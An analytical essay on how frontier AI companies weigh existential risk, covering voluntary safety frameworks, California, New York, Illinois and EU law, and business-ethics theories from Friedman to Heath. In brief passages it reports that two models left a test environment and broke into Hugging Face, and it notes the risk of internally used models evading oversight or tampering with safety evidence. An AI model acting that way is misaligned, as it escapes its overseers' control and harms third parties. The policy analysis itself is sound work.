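# Existential risk in the decisions of AI companies: moral positions, voluntary commitments and conduct

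## What it means for a company to take existential risk into account

Frontier AI companies are firms that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are well-known examples, and China has several more. Leaders of some of these firms have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, or come close to doing so, and their firms continue to build it.

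Leaders of AI companies have warned of existential risk for about as long as the companies have existed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has recorded what they said up to late 2025. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, estimated in 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of going bad.

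Not everyone in the industry talks this way. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the worry as "complete B.S." in 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has suggested that the biggest risk could be missing out, while the head of Google's AI laboratory compares AI to nuclear energy. Altman's tone had softened by 2025. By contrast, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

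An executive can consistently warn of a danger while building it. They might think that someone worse will build the technology anyway, or that the benefits justify the risk, or they might not believe the warning. But if the leaders mean what they have said, the risk ought to affect at least some of their companies' decisions. Specifying what would count as such an effect takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

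### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover. Philosophers draw the edge in slightly different places. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count extinction, a drastic fall in human numbers that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out a world where AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. (Plenty of readers would call that a permanent loss of prospects too.)

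Company policies usually name catastrophic risk, a wider class of very large harms that includes existential risk. Definitions differ greatly in how large a harm must be to count. For Cappelen and colleagues, a catastrophe means millions of deaths. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The world's population is more than a hundred million times the 50 people in SB 53's threshold, so a company can diligently manage catastrophic risk as the law defines it without ever considering extinction.

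A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do more than the law requires, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. The most important of these have been safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company assesses catastrophic risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large developers set up, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic training make a biological weapon. The developer also states when it will test for these capabilities and how the results will affect development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a "voluntary framework", is one example.

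### The decisions that the risk could affect

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, though its release gets most of the public attention. A good part of the risk also depends on decisions by the finance and legal departments.

The company first decides whether to train a model, how large to make it, and when. After training, the company usually uses the model internally to write code and help build its successor. Anthropic treats this stage as a separate danger because AI systems that a company relies on heavily could manipulate how later systems are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. When the company releases the model, it chooses the customers and filters, and whether to offer a service that it can switch off or a downloadable file that it can't recall. Throughout, it also decides how strongly to protect the model's weights, the numbers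 that make up the finished model, since a thief who copies them gets the capability without the safeguards.

Existential risk also bears on how a company uses its money and influence. A company chooses how much of its staff and computing power to give to safety research, how much capital to raise and from whom. It signs contracts with customers, governments and suppliers of chips and data centres, and it lobbies for or against laws that would bind it and its rivals. Capital and contracts matter here because they affect how much money a company would lose by being cautious later. A firm that owes billions for data centres will find it hard to leave them idle while its researchers investigate a worrying test result.

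### The externality

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker. The standard example is a factory whose owner saves money by dumping waste into a river that other people drink from. Human extinction is the extreme case, because it would kill everyone, including people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose a firm worth $1.5 trillion is considering a step, such as an early release, that would earn $20 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the risk anywhere near this precisely.) If everyone dies, the owners lose the firm, so their expected loss as owners is 0.001 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. That is far less than the $20 billion gain, so the step makes financial sense for them.

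With 8.2 billion people alive, an extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk means 8.2 million expected deaths. Economists put a money value on small increases in the risk of death by looking at what people will pay to avoid them. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the expected loss is $8.2 trillion to $82 trillion, or 410 to 4,100 times what the firm earns.

The same sum can run backwards, to find the largest added risk at which the step still looks worthwhile. Write G for the gain, V for the value of the firm, N for the number of people and v for the value of a life. Owners who count only their property go ahead as long as the added risk is below

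$$p = G / V,$$

which is 20/1,500, or about 1 in 75. Someone who counts everybody's life as well goes ahead only below

$$p = G / (V + N v),$$

which is about 1 in 410,000 at the lower value of a life and 1 in 4.1 million at the higher one. So the owners' tolerance for risk is at least 5,000 times too high from everyone else's point of view. No malice or stupidity goes into that result.

Courts normally narrow this gap, because the prospect of being sued for damages makes the owner careful. That doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

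The calculation leaves out several things, which would not all change the result in the same direction. It ignores future generations, so anyone who thinks that the people who would otherwise have lived matter morally will find $82 trillion far too small. Economists also designed the method for small, scattered risks, so using it for the death of everyone at once is questionable.

The calculation also leaves out the owners' own lives. At $10 million a life, a 0.1-percentage-point risk costs each owner $10,000 in expectation. If the firm has two million shareholders, that adds $20 billion to their joint loss, which makes the step a net loss for them as a group. But the people with the most say over the decision often have the most to gain from it. A founder with 2 percent of the shares would still gain $400 million, against an expected loss of $30 million in wealth and $10,000 for the risk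 to their life, though the founder may value survival at much more than $10 million.

Finally, the calculation leaves out benefits to others. Customers usually get more out of a product than its maker does, and AI companies expect their products to speed up medicine. To outweigh the deaths at the lower valuation, the benefits would have to be worth $8.2 trillion, the equivalent of saving about 8.2 million lives. That is conceivable for a technology that might transform medical research. But only benefits that come from the step itself count. If the alternative is to release the same model six months later with better safeguards, releasing it now adds only six months' worth of benefits.

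### Absolute and marginal risk

A company can assess the risk it creates in absolute or marginal terms, and the results can differ greatly. Absolute risk is the whole chance of catastrophe that the company's own systems create. Marginal risk is the difference the company's action makes to the total risk, given what other developers will do anyway. The 0.1 points in the example were marginal risk, because they were an addition to the total chance of extinction.

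Suppose a firm's new model carries a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Whether its release makes the world more dangerous depends on how rivals respond. Three possibilities, with small probabilities simply added together:

| How rivals behave | Total risk if the firm holds back | Total risk if it releases | Marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They take over most of the customers the firm gives up | 4.5% | 2% + 3% = 5% | +0.5 points |
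| They take over the customers and are less careful | 6% | 2% + 3% = 5% | −1 point |
| They speed up in response to the release | 3% | 2% + 5% = 7% | +4 points |

The absolute risk is 2 percent in every row. The marginal risk ranges from a reduction of one percentage point to an increase of four, which is twice the firm's absolute risk. People who disagree about whether a careful company should build dangerous systems often disagree about which row describes the world, and sometimes about whether the last column is the right one to look at.

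The two measures also require different evidence. A company can learn something about absolute risk by testing its own model. To estimate marginal risk, it has to predict what its competitors would do if it held back. It can't observe that scenario, and a company that wants to release has an interest in concluding that its release would add little risk.

### A test: would any finding change a decision?

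A firm takes existential risk into account only if some finding it could make would change one of its decisions.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Researchers measure how much access raises the novices' rate of success. Two companies could run this same experiment and publish identical reports, yet one may have decided in advance to delay the release until its filters work if the increase is large enough, while the other will release the model whatever the result. Only the first is taking the risk into account, because the result can change what it does.

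If the increase is small, both companies release on schedule, and an outsider can't tell them apart. A record of releases is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether a company takes existential risk into account. Stronger evidence would be a rule adopted before the result was known, a test completed before the decision, a person with the authority to block a release, and past cases where a finding changed a plan.

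The change can be smaller than a halt. A company might release to fewer customers, spend more on security, turn down a contract or support a law that it would otherwise have opposed. The finding that prompts the change can also be about something other than the company's own model. For example, a firm that cares about marginal risk might go ahead today but stop on learning that its rivals would stop too.

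As it stands, the test is too easy to pass, because almost any firm would change course on learning that its model was certain to kill everyone next week. A better test is how small an added risk would make the firm change course. The owners in the worked example would refuse a risk above 1 in 75 purely to protect their property, so a firm that acts only when the added risk reaches 1 in 50 may just be looking after itself. A firm that would act on 1 in 100,000 is giving weight to other people's lives. Safety frameworks mostly specify capabilities rather than probabilities, so a firm's threshold can only be estimated roughly, but it is the right thing to estimate.

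There is one more condition. If the law would have forced the change anyway, the company was complying.

### What the law already requires

As of December 2026, a large developer that sells its models worldwide must follow two main sets of rules on catastrophic risk, California's and the European Union's. Rules in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a firm that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a firm must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. With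 each new frontier model, the firm must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger.

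Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The step in the worked example would earn 20,000 times that amount.

The low cap on penalties probably matters less than what the legislature left to the companies. A developer has to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but the legislature set no thresholds itself. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. As the statute is worded, a firm could comply by adopting and following a framework that permits release at almost any level of risk. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

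This was a deliberate choice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed. The state therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on similar grounds, as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Anthropic, which is subject to the state transparency laws and had supported them, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks that the government be given the power to block dangerous releases.

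Coverage is also a weakness, because the 10^26 threshold measures computing power rather than capability. A model that reaches the same capability with less computing power falls outside the definition. Anthropic's proposal would set the threshold ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions and most of the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match those in California's law, often word for word. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the Department of Financial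 Services will be able to write further rules, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office to operate a frontier model in the state.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual audits by independent third parties, which start on January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether each company follows its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so the company still sets the standard. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure.

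The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator power over the model itself. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which by default include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the regulator a report on each model, covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show some other way that they meet the duties.

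The European Commission couldn't enforce any of this for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, and the fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, a significant amount even compared with the $20 billion in the example.

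It is unclear whether the Commission can use these powers well. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

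The United States has no comparable federal statute, and federal politicians may weaken the requirements that states have set. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan draft bill in the House would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

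Much of what these laws now require began as voluntary practice. The California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry norm, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. New York's lawmakers adopted almost the same finding. Developers also began publishing system cards, the documents that accompany new models, voluntarily, and can now satisfy California's reporting duty by putting the required information in one. A large developer that publishes a framework in late 2026 and follows it is obeying the law, and deserves no extra credit for that. The company still largely decides what the framework contains, at least in the American states. It also largely decides whether to stop training or hold back a release when a threshold is crossed, along with almost everything to do with capital, contracts and lobbying.

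A company that writes a promise into the framework SB 53 requires can be penalized for breaking it as long as the promise stays in the text, but the same promise in a separate policy document may carry no such penalty. Anthropic notes in its scaling policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. For promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, the main remaining constraint in California law is the ban on misleading statements, which exempts anything a company said in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

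## First view: obey the law, serve the owners, and leave existential risk to governments

On one view, a company that obeys these laws has done all it should about existential risk. Its managers work for the owners, and governments decide how much danger the public should accept. The classic source is *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay by the economist Milton Friedman (1970). Its examples are pollution, inflation and unemployment, but most of its reasoning also applies to existential risk.

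### Friedman's argument

Friedman argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making "as much money as possible" within society's basic rules. Owners can have other goals, though. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital, its manager should provide hospital care. In both cases the manager is an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others.

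He then argues that "social responsibility" means something only if the executive acts against the owners' interests, for example by cutting pollution further than the law requires or profit justifies. The executive is then spending other people's money, because shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. A large employer that improves its town to make recruiting easier is acting out of ordinary self-interest.

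Friedman calls this a tax. The executive decides whom to tax, how much to take and how to spend it, without any voter's agreement. Shareholders chose the executive to run a business. If executives are going to do the work of civil servants, he argues, the public should select them through a political process. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, points out that this democratic argument takes up more of Friedman's essay than the better-known argument that executives are agents of the owners.

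There is also the practical argument that executives, though experts in their own products, are not chosen for their knowledge of inflation. If they sacrifice profits anyway, shareholders may fire them and customers may go to less scrupulous rivals.

In the worked example, the early release would earn $20 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. On this view, an executive who cancels it spends $20 billion of other people's money because of a risk estimate that no voter has endorsed. Friedman would let the executive give away their salary or resign, since people may do as they like with their own money and time. He also has no objection to a proprietor who gives up profits, so a founder who owned an AI company outright could be as cautious as they wanted.

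Friedman says executives must follow society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". He doesn't explain what ethical custom includes, and an AI executive's duties depend heavily on the definition. Most societies have a strong custom against exposing strangers to deadly danger. If ethical custom includes this, the executive already has a duty concerning extinction, even without a law. If ethical custom means only the industry's normal practice, the duty is much weaker, because AI companies set that practice themselves.

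The essay ends with a narrower rule, that business should pursue profit through open competition "without deception or fraud". This rule would forbid a company to hide an alarming test result, but would allow it to publish the result and release the model anyway.

### Who should set the level of risk?

Bennett calls the underlying problem managerial discretion, meaning how much a theory of business ethics leaves managers to decide for themselves about what is right. An instruction to serve the public good leaves them a great deal to decide. In the worked example, the largest acceptable risk changed tenfold depending on the value placed on a life. An executive who wants to act on humanity's behalf has to choose that value, and nothing qualifies them to choose it for everyone else.

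Executives would not necessarily choose caution either. One who expects AI to cure most diseases might conclude that going faster is better for humanity. Friedman's rule makes it hard for good people to do good, which he accepts because it also makes it hard for evil people to do evil.

The weakness of this argument is that a release also imposes a risk on people who never voted for it, which in Friedman's terms is a tax of 8.2 million expected lives. He could reply that elected legislators were free to forbid the release, but Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, and everyone else has no vote for the legislators who regulate American companies. The democratic argument therefore favours international rules over deference to whichever government has jurisdiction.

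In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, argues for outside rules from the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline and PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. He calls it nonsense to say, as corporate lawyers sometimes do, that shareholders profit only after a company has met every legitimate claim against it. Shareholders, he argues, have often made back their investment and more from companies that never paid for the damage they did. He compares unregulated competition to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive.

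Strine's remedies start with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI does even if nobody can prove carelessness. He would also have courts follow the chain of ownership past shell companies until they reach someone who can pay. These measures would make companies more careful about smaller disasters, but not about extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. Strine would address the fear that AI could replace the human species by tightening the constraints on the companies most likely to deploy it.

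Unlike Friedman, Strine wants corporate leaders to have a legal duty to consider workers, consumers and society as well as stockholders (*Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, 2025). He thinks this becomes more important when regulation is less likely. So he agrees that governments should set the limits, but he doesn't think managers can ignore everyone except the owners until they do.

### What the owners want

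Friedman argues that an executive has to do what the owners want, which he assumes is generally to make money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept this duty but dispute his assumption about what owners want. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom buy electric cars because they worry about the climate. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

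Friedman argues that the company should make money and leave its owners to give it away if they like. Hart and Zingales agree that this works for charity, but argue that it fails when the same act produces both the profit and the damage and nobody can cheaply undo the damage. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that mass killers use. A shareholder troubled by this could spend the dividends on gun control, but it may be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

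Extinction is the extreme case, because no one could use dividends to repair it. Shareholders could try to offset the risk beforehand by spending the $20 billion from the early release on preventing pandemics. If that cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points, the overall risk would fall. But nobody knows whether it would, and each shareholder would be tempted to let the others donate. Delaying the release avoids both problems.

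Hart and Zingales put this in a small model. A company can take a clean action or a dirty one, with profits π_clean and π_dirty, and the dirty action does damage d to other people. A shareholder who gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1 votes for the clean action if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{dirty} - \pi_{clean}}{d}.$$

The size of the shareholding drops out, because the model assumes that people feel responsible for damage in proportion to their stake.

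In the worked example, the early release is the dirty action. It earns the owners $18.5 billion after subtracting their expected property losses, and it costs everyone else between $8.2 trillion and $82 trillion. The threshold for λ is therefore about 1/440 at the lower value of a life and 1/4,400 at the higher one. Shareholders who value a dollar of harm to strangers at a quarter of a cent of their own money would vote to hold back. The model leaves out damage to the shareholders themselves, and including it would make them more cautious.

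Hart and Zingales recognise that a rival might take the market and do more damage, and they leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway.

Companies rarely ask their owners, which is surprising if owners are this easy to persuade. Hart and Zingales explain part of this with what they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder who cares only about money plans to make a clean company dirty, and offers more for it than its shares are worth. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they sell, even if most would have voted against the plan. American law now makes such takeovers difficult, but the drift may continue because many boards and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales think this belief is wrong.

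Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. This would do little at companies whose founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes, and they name Google and Facebook as prominent examples. Still, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower a company's value.

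Even selfish shareholders may have reason to object if they also own other assets. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, defines universal ownership theory as the proposal that widely diversified investors have a financial interest in reducing risks to the whole market. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* extends the idea to rare catastrophes that could ruin an entire portfolio.

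The $20 billion from the early release is 1.33 percent of the firm's value. An investor who keeps 2 percent of their savings in the firm gains 0.027 percent of those savings, and takes on an extra 0.1 percent chance of losing all of them. That is a bad bet, with an expected loss nearly four times the gain. It only starts to pay for someone with more than 7.5 percent of their savings in the firm. (This ignores effects on the investor's other holdings. Rivals might lose business, while companies that use the model might gain.)

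The investor would also die, so someone with $1 million in savings who values their own life at $10 million would refuse any added risk above about 1 in 41,000, compared with 1 in 75 for the owners in the worked example. Diversification therefore greatly reduces the risk an investor would accept, but this investor still tolerates about a hundred times more risk than someone who values everyone's life at $10 million.

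So an executive who follows Friedman faithfully, and whose shareholders are mostly ordinary savers, should probably cancel the release. But fund managers vote on the savers' behalf, and *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) gives two reasons to expect little from them. Most companies worldwide are private or have a controlling owner, so index funds have limited influence. The funds also bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change, so they have very weak incentives to address it.

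Fund managers have a weaker incentive to prevent extinction than the loss of the whole fund would suggest, because they earn only a small fee on the assets and can't show clients the return on averting a catastrophe. They may also not be looking for this kind of risk. Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking*, an opinion piece, separates concerns about catastrophic or existential harm from the governance risks that investors already largely take into account.

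### Harms that the law permits

Some shareholders care only about money, and some have most of their wealth in one firm. The philosopher Joseph Heath would restrain their company too. His market failures approach justifies profit-seeking on the grounds that, under perfect competition, self-interest leads to an efficient result, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A company that profits because those conditions have failed loses this justification. Heath concludes that managers should behave as if they were in a perfectly competitive market, where they couldn't pollute for free or deceive their customers.

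A review of Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists the resulting rules. Companies should minimise negative externalities and should not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections. Both rules apply where the law does not cover a company's conduct. Bennett explains that regulators would have to spend far more on monitoring and enforcement if every manager treated the law as one more cost to calculate.

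Heath's rule on externalities would forbid the early release in the worked example. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist with a Chicago doctorate who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that AI risk falls where markets work badly. Heath's view lets people who like markets accept that and still support the pursuit of profit. It changes Friedman's position less than the other available repairs do, because managers still aim to make money for shareholders and have no general mission to improve the world.

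It still leaves managers with a good deal of discretion. In Bennett's example, the oil cartel keeps prices too high, while pollution that nobody pays for keeps them too low. These two market failures partly cancel out, so a producer who left the cartel for ethical reasons might make things worse. A close parallel in AI is an agreement between developers to release models more slowly. It would restrict competition, which Heath says managers should normally avoid, but it might also reduce the externality. Heath answers critics that such cases are rare and that pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad, which is probably true of most industries.

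Efficiency also can't settle a conflict between people who want different things. A patient with a terminal illness might accept some risk of extinction for an earlier cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might not. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue raise the deeper objection that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition.

In his stakeholder theory, Edward Freeman rejects the idea that managers answer mainly to shareholders. *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its objectives. Employees, customers, suppliers and local communities are the usual examples. By this definition, everyone alive is a stakeholder in a company whose product could cause human extinction.

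That seems to make the theory useless as a guide, and Bennett complains that managers have to decide whose interests count and how to weigh them against each other. The weighing is easier than usual for extinction, because every group would lose everything. *Financing Our Final Hour*, a book chapter on finance and global catastrophe, notes that such an outcome would be wrong under most moral theories, though for different reasons. Friedman's worry that "one man's good" is another's evil has little force here. People can still disagree about how much risk a faster cure for cancer is worth, and managers can't use stakeholder theory to settle that.

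### Can a company have moral duties?

Friedman's more basic objection is that "only people can have responsibilities", and that a corporation, as an artificial person, has at most artificial ones. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask what an AI company owes humanity.

The philosopher Peter French disagreed in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). A company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for what counts as a company decision. When people follow those rules, the company can intend a result for its own reasons, even if no individual in it wanted that result. French thought this was enough to make a company a moral agent.

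Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the idea a firmer basis in *Group Agency* (2011). Part of their argument concerns what happens when groups vote on several connected questions. Suppose a board will release a model only if the safety tests were reliable and the safeguards are strong enough:

| | Were the tests reliable? | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
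| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and follows the answers, it releases the model, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. An outsider couldn't work out the board's decision by counting the directors who favour a release. List and Pettit consider a group responsible when it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A well-run AI company seems to meet all three conditions.

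They also worry that if nobody holds the group responsible, the blame that falls on individuals may add up to much less than the harm deserves. Each director in the example voted honestly, and if the model causes a disaster, B and C can point out that they opposed its release.

If French, List and Pettit are all wrong that a company can be a moral agent, the duties belong to the people in the company. A driver who speeds past a school on an employer's orders is responsible for speeding, whether or not the trucking company is a moral agent. The owners' instructions don't excuse a manager either, since owners can't permit a manager to do what they have no right to do themselves. On Friedman's account of responsibility, the executives of an AI company would therefore bear more responsibility, because the company couldn't share the blame.

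### When the law comes too late

Many people who agree with Friedman about ordinary business would still object that AI develops faster than legislators act, and that AI companies help write the laws.

Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to leave to politics. He replied that people who make it are admitting that they have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they couldn't get by democratic ones. He thought the remedy for a bad law was a better one. This is a good reply for most causes, and it has some force for AI too, because a law would also bind a careful company's rivals, which the company can't restrain by itself.

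The reply depends on there being time to correct mistakes. Strine recalls that London's famous fog was really pollution from coal and other dirty fuels, which disappeared after the government regulated it. Many people suffered first, but the survivors benefited from the regulation. Friedman calls the frustration of good people "a small price to pay" for protection against bad ones. He may be right when the result is a few more years of smog, but a law passed after extinction would help no one.

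The influence of companies on the law is a bigger problem for Friedman. His reply assumes that voters have decided what the law should be, but a law may be missing only because companies lobbied against it. By Strine's account, American politicians of both parties seemed to support sensible AI rules in 2024, with the industry's backing. By June 2025, federal politicians were trying to stop the states from regulating AI, and the industry was pushing for neither advance rules nor liability for harm. Companies often complain about a patchwork of state laws, but Strine replies that those that also oppose national rules are simply opposed to regulation.

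Friedman's essay sets no limit on lobbying, and a manager who only maximised profit would fight any rule that cost more to obey than to defeat. It is hard to leave existential risk to governments if companies lobby this way. The view works only if companies follow something like Heath's rule against opposing regulation that corrects market failures. They must also tell governments what they know, since legislators can't regulate a danger that only the developer has measured. Strine would go further and require a supermajority of shareholders to approve any plan for political spending.

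Companies also can't rely on better laws for guidance before those laws exist. Since California lets developers choose their own thresholds, a manager who wants only to obey the law still has to decide how much risk is too much. Bennett advises following the spirit of the law and warns against treating its silence as approval, since legislators may welcome restraint that they had practical reasons not to require. By that standard, a developer can't treat SB 53's silence on thresholds as permission to set them so high that no model would reach them.

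## Second view: build at the frontier, but more carefully than the others

People who think the law will come too late can also build the technology themselves and try to do it better. Founders of several AI companies have justified taking part by arguing that powerful AI is coming in any case, so the world is safer if careful people are among those building it. This participation argument is the main justification a company can offer for continuing to build a technology that it warns could cause extinction.

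### Where the argument came from

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

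Google worried them because it had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He feared that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to create a dictatorship, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

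OpenAI's founders had a particular rival in mind, and much of their case depended on who it was. DeepMind's founders started in 2010, when few people were trying to build general AI, and had no comparable rival. Hassabis's position today is closer to the participation argument. In January 2026 an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with him.

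In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that to have influence it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after working at OpenAI, makes the same case. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

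### What has to be true

The fullest recent statement comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says Anthropic's founders believed that their company could make the total risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it.
2. The builder's choices change how dangerous it is.
3. Safety research and influence need a place at the frontier.
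4. The company lowers risk by more than it raises it by speeding up the race.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the strongest case that AI is coming anyway. He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation. If one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

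He also argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, so AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is the easiest of his premises to accept. Whether a terrorist can use a model to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

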